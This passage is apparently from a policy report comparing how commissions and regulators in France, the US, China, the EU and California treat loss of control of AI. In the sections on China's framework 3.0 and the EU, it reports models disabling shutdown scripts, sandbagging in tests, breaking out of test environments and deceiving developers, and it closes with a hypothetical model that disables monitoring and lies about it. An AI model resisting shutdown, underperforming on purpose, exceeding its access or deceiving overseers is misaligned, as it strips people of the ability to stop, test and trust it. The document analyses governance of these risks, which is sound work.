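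The commission's handling of the evidence on existential risk can fairly be called "unscientific". That criticism does not apply to its central factual claim, that the AI of early 2024 would not end humanity, which is supported by test results that Britain's AI Safety Institute published two months later. The commission's mistake was to draw a conclusion about later models from a fact about existing ones. This is harder to excuse because the commission itself expected machines to overtake people in many areas, which made it necessary to ask whether people could still stop them. The dangers given in its chapter on smarter machines are information bubbles, displaced workers and concentrated power.

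### Gladstone AI: a contractor's case for legal limits

*An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI* is a contractor's report, not a commission's advice or official policy. The State Department bought it under a $250,000 contract from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that trains government officials in AI. The first page states that the recommendations do not reflect the views of the department or the US government, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

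The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022, after briefings by Gladstone AI, it invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract, and its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris and the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, delivered a 247-page report in February 2024.

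Gladstone AI's report *Defense in Depth* describes two dangers. "Weaponization" is the deliberate use of AI for catastrophic attacks, for example with biological weapons or malicious software. "Loss of control" is the possibility that advanced systems outmanoeuvre the people who built them. The report says there is reason to believe such systems "may be uncontrollable if they are developed using current techniques" and could act against people by default. It argues that competition makes both dangers worse, because the first company to reach AGI can expect most of the profits, so companies have little commercial reason to spend time on safety.

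The report's main remedy was to limit the total amount of computation used to train a model. A new federal agency would set two thresholds. Companies could freely train models below the lower threshold, but would need the government's permission to train or release models above it. Training a model above the upper threshold would be illegal. As an example, the report suggested that the agency could set this ceiling just above the computing power used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The agency could raise the ceiling once there was enough evidence that leading models were safe, or lower it if testers found dangerous abilities.

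Gladstone also wanted the authorities to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, with possible prison sentences for offenders. It proposed federal money for alignment research and tighter controls on chips. According to Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*, the plan was to start with interim safeguards, make them law, and then extend them to other countries.

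Computing power appeals to regulators because advanced chips are scarce and physical, so inspectors can count them. But a fixed ceiling becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose a model of a certain ability takes 100 units of computing power to train, the law sets the ceiling there, and engineers halve the requirement every year. After three years the same model takes 12.5 units, and a developer who uses the full 100 can lawfully build a far more capable one. The Harrises and Beall recognised this problem and suggested that the agency might block publication of research that makes training more efficient, though they conceded that this could harm American industry and prove unworkable.

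The evidence was too thin to support such drastic measures. Gladstone's three experts had spoken to more than 200 people over 13 months, including American and Canadian officials and staff at leading AI companies, cloud providers and safety organisations. Those interviews could establish that employees were worried and that companies felt pressure to hurry, but not that future systems will turn against people by default, since nobody had built those systems. Even if the experts were right about the danger, a ban may not have been the best response. Companies were already planning training runs 10 or 100 times larger, and the suggested ceiling would have stopped those runs until the agency was satisfied.

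Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the US government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban. The government's policy was to require more transparency from developers above a threshold, without forbidding anything. Allen also asked whether a ban on publishing weights would move that work to Europe. The State Department did not answer the magazine's questions about the report or whether the bureau had decided to monitor AI. President Trump revoked the main transparency requirement in January 2025, which moved federal policy further from the plan.

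### The US-China commission: a race to AGI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members. All 12 voted for the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

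The proposal would give the government authority and funding for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The commission named no budget, deadline or responsible agency for the programme as a whole.

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of the definition describes a much more powerful system than the first. "Every task" would include finding flaws in computer security and persuading guards to open doors, so a system that met the definition would be unusually hard to contain, which the commission did not mention.

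None of the 32 recommendations concerns the safety, alignment or testing of AI models. The commissioners did not ask for a shutdown procedure, or even a study of the risks, for the national programme to build a machine more capable than any person. Their recommendations on safety cover other products. For instance, they wanted investigators to check the safety certificates of Chinese consumer products and medical devices, and regulators to be able to recall dangerous goods sold online. They also proposed restrictions on advanced humanoid robots from China, because of who controls the technology.

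The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission presents its evidence for the race in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the proposal. The chapter describes Chinese investment in detail, including a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund announced in May 2024 and Huawei's attempts to replace Nvidia's chips and software. It also reports that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Alibaba's chairman put Chinese firms at least two years behind. But the chapter's discussion of chips, computing power and models does not mention AGI or offer evidence that China had a comparable programme to build it.

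The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. That criticism is reasonable for the chapter's step from competition in AI to a state programme for AGI, but too harsh for its study of industrial competition, which is thorough. The commissioners' concern about a shrinking American lead looked more justified in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning tasks. A smaller lead strengthens the case for protecting chips and model weights, but it does not show that the United States could control AGI after winning the race.

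The Manhattan Project was also an unfortunate model for the commission to choose. Before its physicists tested a bomb, they calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. A programme modelled on theirs would have good reason to include a similar inquiry.

Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners in February 2025 and found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but little interest in regulating AI companies. Congress had not created the programme by the end of 2025. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission that November, and his order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but its stated goal was to speed up scientific research with AI, not to develop AGI.

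### Sweden's AI Commission

The Swedish government appointed its AI Commission in December 2023, with Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chairman of BP and Volvo, as chair. It asked the commission to propose ways to strengthen the development and use of AI in Sweden sustainably and securely. The mandate's word for "securely", *säkert*, can also mean "safely", so members could have taken it to cover anything from cyberattacks to loss of control.

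The commission delivered its roadmap ahead of schedule, on 26 November 2024, with 75 proposals. One was a shared workshop where public authorities could develop AI tools, and in 2025 the government assigned preparatory work on it to the tax and social insurance agencies. Sweden had no AI safety institute at the time. When governments launched an international network of such institutes a few days before the roadmap appeared, Sweden took part only through the EU, while France joined as a separate member. The table below does not rank the roadmap because its mandate and best-known proposals do not show how the commission's members judged loss of control.

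### Different questions about the same technology

Much of the disagreement came from which systems each report judged. The French commission looked mainly at models already in use and found no threat to humanity. Gladstone considered what companies might build next with the same methods. The US-China commission also considered future systems, but the danger it saw was that China might build them first. The test results of 2024 were compatible with all three positions, which is partly why they did not reduce the disagreement.

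| Report | Authors | Mandate | View of loss of control | Strongest related recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French Artificial Intelligence Commission, March | 15 appointed experts | Help put France at the forefront of AI | Mentioned: existential threats are hypothetical but call for vigilance | Build capacity to evaluate AI systems (€15 million over five years) | Government announced an evaluation institute in January 2025 |
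| Gladstone AI, March | Three people at a contractor | Help a State Department bureau decide whether to monitor AI risks | Assessed: current techniques may produce uncontrollable systems | Outlaw training above a computing limit and license large models below it | No public response from the department; never official policy |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, November | 12 members appointed by congressional leaders | Report on the security effects of economic ties with China | No step: none of the recommendations addresses it | None; proposed a race to AGI | Congress had not created the programme by the end of 2025 |
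| Sweden's AI Commission, November | Appointed experts | Strengthen the development and use of AI | Not ranked | Not ranked | Government began work on a shared AI workshop |

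## China, 2019–2026: from "safe and controllable" to loss of control as a listed risk

China's cabinet, the State Council, promised to keep AI development safe, reliable and "controllable" in its national AI strategy of July 2017, before any of the commissions described so far had reported. That promise had little to do with machines escaping human control. A national standards committee added loss of control to its list of AI risks in September 2024, and two years later it described models that had refused to shut down.

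### What "controllable" covers

The usual Chinese phrase is *anquan kekong*. *Anquan* means both "safe" and "secure", much like *säkert* in the Swedish mandate, so translators must choose one or print both. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, translates a longer slogan as "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

"Controllable" has at least four senses. It can mean that technology works dependably. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 lists controllability with safety, reliability and fairness as qualities of AI technology that need improvement, according to a 2024 report on AI risk, *人工智能风险治理报告*, by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry.

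The phrase can also mean that China does not depend on foreign suppliers. In 2014 the banking regulator told banks to raise the share of "secure and controllable" technology in their systems to 75% by 2019, which foreign companies understood as pressure to buy Chinese products. The policy, which the regulator suspended in 2015, also required suppliers to give officials their source code. This requirement reflects a third sense, that the state can inspect and supervise the technology. The fourth sense is that people command the system, and only this one is the opposite of loss of control as defined at the start.

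All four ideas appear in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. According to the committee's English text, organisations in key sectors should regularly audit the reliability and "controllability" of their AI systems. The industry should diversify its supply of chips and software. Systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity should be registered, and AI in government and infrastructure should "remain subject to human control".

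The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, is no more precise. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of it for AI. In general use, the word means either that something stops working according to rules or human wishes, as when a car's brakes fail, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. TC260 also used "loss of control" in this ordinary sense when discussing systems that break down after misuse or an outside attack.

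The slogan alone is therefore weak evidence of concern about advanced AI. Concordia AI inferred such concern from an essay on national security because its author repeated the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable". The author may have been concerned about advanced AI, but the same phrase would also fit an essay about foreign chips.

### The expert committee and the right to stop a machine

China's nearest equivalent to an expert commission is the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee. An office led by the Ministry of Science and Technology appointed it in early 2019, with Xue Lan, a public policy professor at Tsinghua, as chair. One member, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

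In June 2019 the committee published eight principles, available in English as *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* in an online archive run by Georgetown University researchers. Under the principle on safety and controllability, AI systems should be transparent and reliable, and people should be able to audit, supervise and trace them. Under another, developers and users should respect people's right to know about AI's possible risks. In the last, "agile governance", the committee called for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI. Two months earlier, the EU's expert group had removed a similar request from its guidelines. The Chinese committee kept its request but, like the EU group in its draft, didn't assign the research to anyone, so the request ranks as "recommended".

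The committee went further in its ethical norms of 25 September 2021, published within days of the British strategy that mentioned non-aligned AGI. The committee wrote that humans should be free to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control.

A customer can leave a chatbot by closing it, but the chatbot goes on serving everyone else. Only someone with access to the computers it runs on can suspend it. The committee did not specify whether users, operators or the state should have that right, and it did not ask developers to show that suspension would work.

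The norms carried no penalties. Some duties to let people opt out became law, but not because of the committee. A privacy law passed in August 2021 lets people refuse important decisions made solely by automated means. Rules in force since March 2022 require apps to let users switch off personalised recommendations. The regulator had published a draft of those rules a month before the norms appeared.

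The right to suspend a system has no such counterpart. The closest is a set of ethics review rules that the science ministry and nine other bodies brought into force in December 2023. They require a second review by outside experts for highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health. The reviewers must consider controllability, but the rules do not include a shutdown test.

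### Versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the safety framework

After 2021, the standards committee TC260 took the lead. It is part of China's official standards system, not an expert commission, and works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Companies and research institutes help write its documents. It has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

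| | 1.0, 2024 | 2.0, 2025 | 3.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where loss of control appears | Last entry in the risk list, under ethics | Among wider social risks, and in a new governing principle | Among the faults of existing models, as well as in the two earlier places |
| Related measure | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and one-click control | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
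| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding |

In version 1.0, TC260 titled the entry "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" and described a risk of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources", replicating itself, becoming self-aware, "seeking for external power, and attempting to seize control from humans".

A table at the end of version 1.0 pairs every risk with a technical countermeasure. For uncontrollable AI, the countermeasure is that systems used in government departments, critical infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". The table assigns the same measure to a much milder risk, that AI will unsettle traditional views of employment, fertility and education. The measure also fits uncontrollable AI poorly, because it depends on where an organisation uses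 AI rather than on what the AI can do. It would not cover a model that copied itself out of a software company's research laboratory.

Elsewhere in version 1.0, the committee recommended measures more relevant to loss of control. It said developers should devise reliable alignment methods and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, and users should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. But it did not connect these measures to the entry on uncontrollable AI.

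In version 2.0, the committee wrote that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence "cannot be excluded" and could create "risks of vying with humanity for control". The translation is from *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The list of dangerous behaviour is otherwise almost the same as in version 1.0. The new sentence is no more alarming than the one in version 1.0, and "cannot be excluded" may even be weaker than "there is a risk".

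The larger change was in the surrounding text, where the committee added a governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a new appendix in which the committee wrote that people should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. Against loss of control, the committee suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker cuts a system off automatically when something goes wrong, and one-click control lets a person cut it off. Both are more specific than "emergency management", but they work only if the system cannot interfere with them.

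Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, the European standards bodies' expert in China. A system's level depends on where and how widely people use it and on how intelligent it is. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had also proposed five levels but ranked applications only by the harm they could do. Because the Chinese levels depend partly on intelligence, a very capable general-purpose model could in principle be assigned a high level before anyone has chosen a use for it.

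### What happened on the way to binding rules

The CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes version 2.0 as a "technical document" of the standards committee. Companies are not legally required to follow it. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk framework from NIST in the United States, but expect China to turn its guidance into standards and regulation much faster. Some evidence supports this expectation, since the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement version 1.0 four months after its release, and standards for labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025.

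Loss of control, by contrast, did not carry over into the first national standards. In February 2024, before version 1.0, the committee had advised caution, in a technical document on generative AI, about AI that might deceive people or replicate itself. Its draft of a national standard that May did not specify such long-term risks, as a speaker noted in *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The final versions of China's first national standards on AI security also dealt with current harms rather than risks from frontier AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

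Version 1.0 had proposed emergency response as the remedy. On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 appeared, the committee issued guidelines for classifying and responding to AI incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. An official who followed them would have a procedure for grading an AI incident but no specific instructions for handling a model that resisted its operators.

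Lawmakers revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added a clause on AI, which Concordia AI describes as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers. A binding regulation on AI companions followed in 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers that regulation and the standards committee's 90-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The report proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene but, unlike the regulation, is not binding.

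### Version 3.0: from a future risk to reported behaviour

The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice from the state news agency Xinhua, names two bodies that helped write the framework, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. Much of the expertise therefore came from bodies close to the regulator. *Anquan kekong* remains part of the guiding principle.

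TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has much more on loss of control than earlier versions. In the preface, the committee wrote that AI was beginning to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction would exceed human foresight and control. The committee also called for research on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks.

The committee also listed "behaviour that departs from expectations" among the faults of present-day models, beside false answers and weak safeguards. It wrote that models may seize permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives three examples from industry reports:

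- Some models kept working after an order to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems.

The committee named no companies, but the last example fits a break-in by OpenAI's agents that July. The committee concluded that such behaviour creates new problems for keeping models operable and interruptible and for trusting safety tests. The first example also shows the weak point of version 2.0, because a model that can disable a shutdown script might also disable a one-click control that relies on one. The evidence is second-hand, and the committee gave no rates or test conditions. Still, loss of control now counts as "assessed" as well as "recommended", because the text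 describes a mechanism and its consequences.

Version 3.0 remains voluntary, and the framework sets no penalty for a company that ignores the entry on deceptive models. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, called it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the CAC has reason to read it closely, though outsiders cannot easily observe this pressure.

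### The advisers behind the change

Several Chinese experts had made the case to people in power. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025. That summer, at China's main AI conference, Zheng warned that self-improving AI could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The same concern appears in the preface to version 3.0. Zheng may have influenced it, but by 2026 researchers in many countries were discussing self-improving AI.

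Other specialists had set up their own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a network of existing institutions rather than a commission with a mandate to recommend policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its founding as a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China.

Official advisers did not all agree. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that, in the months after version 2.0, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. Germany's Enquete Commission had reasoned similarly in 2020. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led forum, proposed that the UN coordinate cross-border evaluations, early warning and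 emergency response.

Testing has developed further than law. The standards committee has set up a working group on AI safety, and in February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to the safety tests it had launched in 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. So China has state-backed staff working on the subject, as Britain has had since 2023.

### Concern about machines, or about the state's control?

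Party leaders may be growing worried about advanced AI. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a discussion from May 2026, a speaker said safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that leaders "haven't made up their mind". The framework's history fits that description. Its drafters moved from a remark about self-aware machines to specific behaviour that engineers can test for, which suggests that their concern is more than rhetoric.

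Or the language may mainly serve the state's wish to control information. Sheehan and Singer identify politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. That does not rule out concern about loss of control, because they also describe a fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". A party that wants to supervise everything has good reason to worry about AI that is beyond anyone's control.

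Diplomacy may be another motive. The committee wrote version 1.0 to carry out Xi's global initiative and supplied official English translations of the first two versions. An analyst in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said Beijing had used earlier talks with Washington mainly to gather information and had often sent diplomats who lacked technical knowledge. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, judged China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety "low".

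All three versions came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, which makes it less likely that the committee wrote version 3.0 for Xi's meeting with President Trump shortly afterwards. Sheehan and Singer note that in 2025 China saved a different AI initiative for the UN meetings a week after cybersecurity week, and they conclude that version 2.0 was aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The document could also have a diplomatic purpose, but that alone does not explain its detailed advice to engineers.

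If the CAC delayed a model that censors itself perfectly but hides its abilities from testers and disables its off-switch, and did so at some cost to a Chinese company, that would be stronger evidence of concern about loss of control itself than any of these texts. The binding rules and standards in force are designed to catch a different model, one that sometimes discusses forbidden political subjects but always stops when told to. A mandatory shutdown test with published results would also be good evidence, as would applying the same test to the government's own systems.

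If the diplomatic reading is right and officials care about loss of control only in dealings with other countries, the topic should appear often in translated documents and speeches but rarely in budgets, internal guidance and Chinese-language standards. The analyst quoted by Axios also proposed watching whether China sends technical experts to its talks with the United States, which resumed in May 2026.

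The evidence so far suggests that Chinese specialists and some officials are genuinely concerned about loss of control, but it does not yet show a willingness to burden developers to address it. On 10 September 2026, days before version 3.0 appeared, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk. The next month it reported on new drafts of a general AI law, but these came from experts, not the legislature.

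## The EU code of practice and California's working group, 2024–2025: wording that became legal duties

China's safety framework was still voluntary in late 2026, but by then experts in the EU and California had helped write texts that oblige AI developers to assess loss of control and report some cases of it. This comparison includes California, although it is a state, because the proposals of its governor's expert group became part of a statute in just over three months.

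### From Bletchley to recital 110

Recitals, which form the preamble of an EU law, help courts and officials interpret the articles but create no duties themselves. Recital 110 of the AI Act concerns the "systemic risks" of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, international approaches had identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments endorsed at a British summit in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators settled the main terms of the Act. The EU's own expert group had dropped its explanation of how alignment could fail from its 2019 guidelines, so the concern seems to have reached the Act through the summit.

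The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The Act's articles are vaguer and do not mention loss of control. They limit systemic risks to those specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators left the details to a code of practice.

### How the code's list of risks changed

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code in autumn 2024. Three of the four working groups wrote the chapter on safety and security. Their chairs were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. These experts resembled an expert commission, but unlike most commissions, they wrote rules for companies rather than proposals for a government to consider.

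The drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Before the final round, they collected comments through a survey and workshops with AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They listed loss of control as a systemic risk from the first draft onward. The first draft also had a separate entry for AI that automates AI research. The final version, published in July 2025, lists the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models as one possible cause of loss of control.

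The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote that the drafters had "seesawed" on systemic risk, and that early drafts also listed infringements of fundamental rights. The final list has four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination became one of the examples companies consider when they look for further risks.

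This reversed the priorities of the French, German and Dutch reports of 2018 to 2021, which had put discrimination first and set advanced AI aside. The Act still covers discrimination through its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. But a 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for these uses and left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

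### What a signatory must do about loss of control

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains ten commitments. Applied to loss of control, they lead a company through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework with measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do. Its model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers. The company also estimates when a future model will pass the highest tier that any of its models has reached.
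2. It describes scenarios in which people could lose control of the model. It may not skip this step by deciding that the risk is irrelevant, because the four specified risks always apply.
3. It tests the model with methods that reduce the chance of the model deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly. Outside evaluators must test it too, unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.
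4. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before going ahead. In the meantime it may have to withhold, restrict or recall the model.
5. It secures the model against theft, including theft by the model itself. The drafters counted AI models among possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees.
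6. It sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the day of release. The report explains why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that would no longer hold. The company usually updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months.
7. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

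Suppose a company defines a tier that a model reaches when it can install a working copy of itself on a rented server in 50% of trials. The company's new model succeeds in 45%. If the safety margin is ten percentage points, the company should treat the tier as reached and apply the protections it planned for that level. The code sets no figures of its own, so the company chooses both the threshold and the margin, and the code requires it to justify those choices to the AI Office.

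### The law behind the voluntary code

The binding duties come from the Act. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page lists four of them, which the code makes more specific:

| Subject | Binding duty in Article 55 | What the voluntary code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks by testers | Precautions against deception; outside evaluators |
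| Risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Loss of control always counts; tiers, a safety margin and a decision on whether to proceed |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Deadlines of two to 15 days |
| Security | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | Measures against a model copying itself out |

A company that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it meets the Article 55 duties in another way. Recital 110 and the code would make it hard to argue that loss of control is not a systemic risk. The concern therefore ranks as "made binding" on the five-step scale, although only the voluntary code defines it.

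By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began. According to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials can demand information or access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. They intend to start with technical discussions and use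 these powers when those are not enough.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the formal requests that the AI Office sent on 24 August, which included extra questions under Article 55 for the most advanced developers. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says that the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient.

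A Commission spokesman had already raised the possibility of recalls in September, telling providers it was "high time" to get their house in order (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the AI Office had not opened a formal case. It was preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

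### California's veto and the working group

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law based on size and cost could overlook smaller models that were just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether people used a system in a high-risk setting.

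Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They advised on policy without endorsing or opposing any bill.

In their June 2025 final report, the experts classed loss of control as a kind of malfunction in which a model acts harmfully without a person directly controlling it. They wrote that evidence for the concern had grown since their March draft, which places it at "assessed". Their proposals covered advanced AI in general, and they did not ask for SB 1047's shutdown requirement or any other safeguard specific to loss of control.

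Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025. He added duties on transparency and incidents after the working group reported, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

| What the experts proposed | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
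| Publish safety practices and test results | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Independent assessment of risks | No audit; large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | Absent |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for employees who work on serious safety risks; large developers must also offer an anonymous channel |
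| A system for reporting incidents | Reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Thresholds that officials can update and that consider more than computing power | Computing power and revenue; a state department recommends updates each year |

The close match in substance and timing is good evidence that the working group influenced the law, but it was not the only influence. Three advocacy organisations sponsored the bill, and Wiener had pursued similar aims in SB 1047. Stix and colleagues connect SB 53's mention of loss of control to the experts' report, but SB 1047 had already addressed models that act with little human oversight. The statute also goes further than the experts did by tying loss of control to particular duties.

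### SB 53's definitions

SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a serious crime; or evading the control of its developer or user.

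A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

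Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent oversight. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* digest, they must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may learn little from them.

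### A model evades control in a test and nobody is hurt

Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model an ordinary programming task in an isolated environment. The model disables the monitoring software, tells the developer the software is still running, and spends six hours on an internal server it was not supposed to reach. An engineer then switches it off. The model has caused no injury or damage.

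The EU's AI Act does not appear to require an incident report for the escape. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The code's term for the escape is a "near miss", meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and reconsider their frameworks if near misses suggest that a risk is unacceptable, but they do not have to report them separately.

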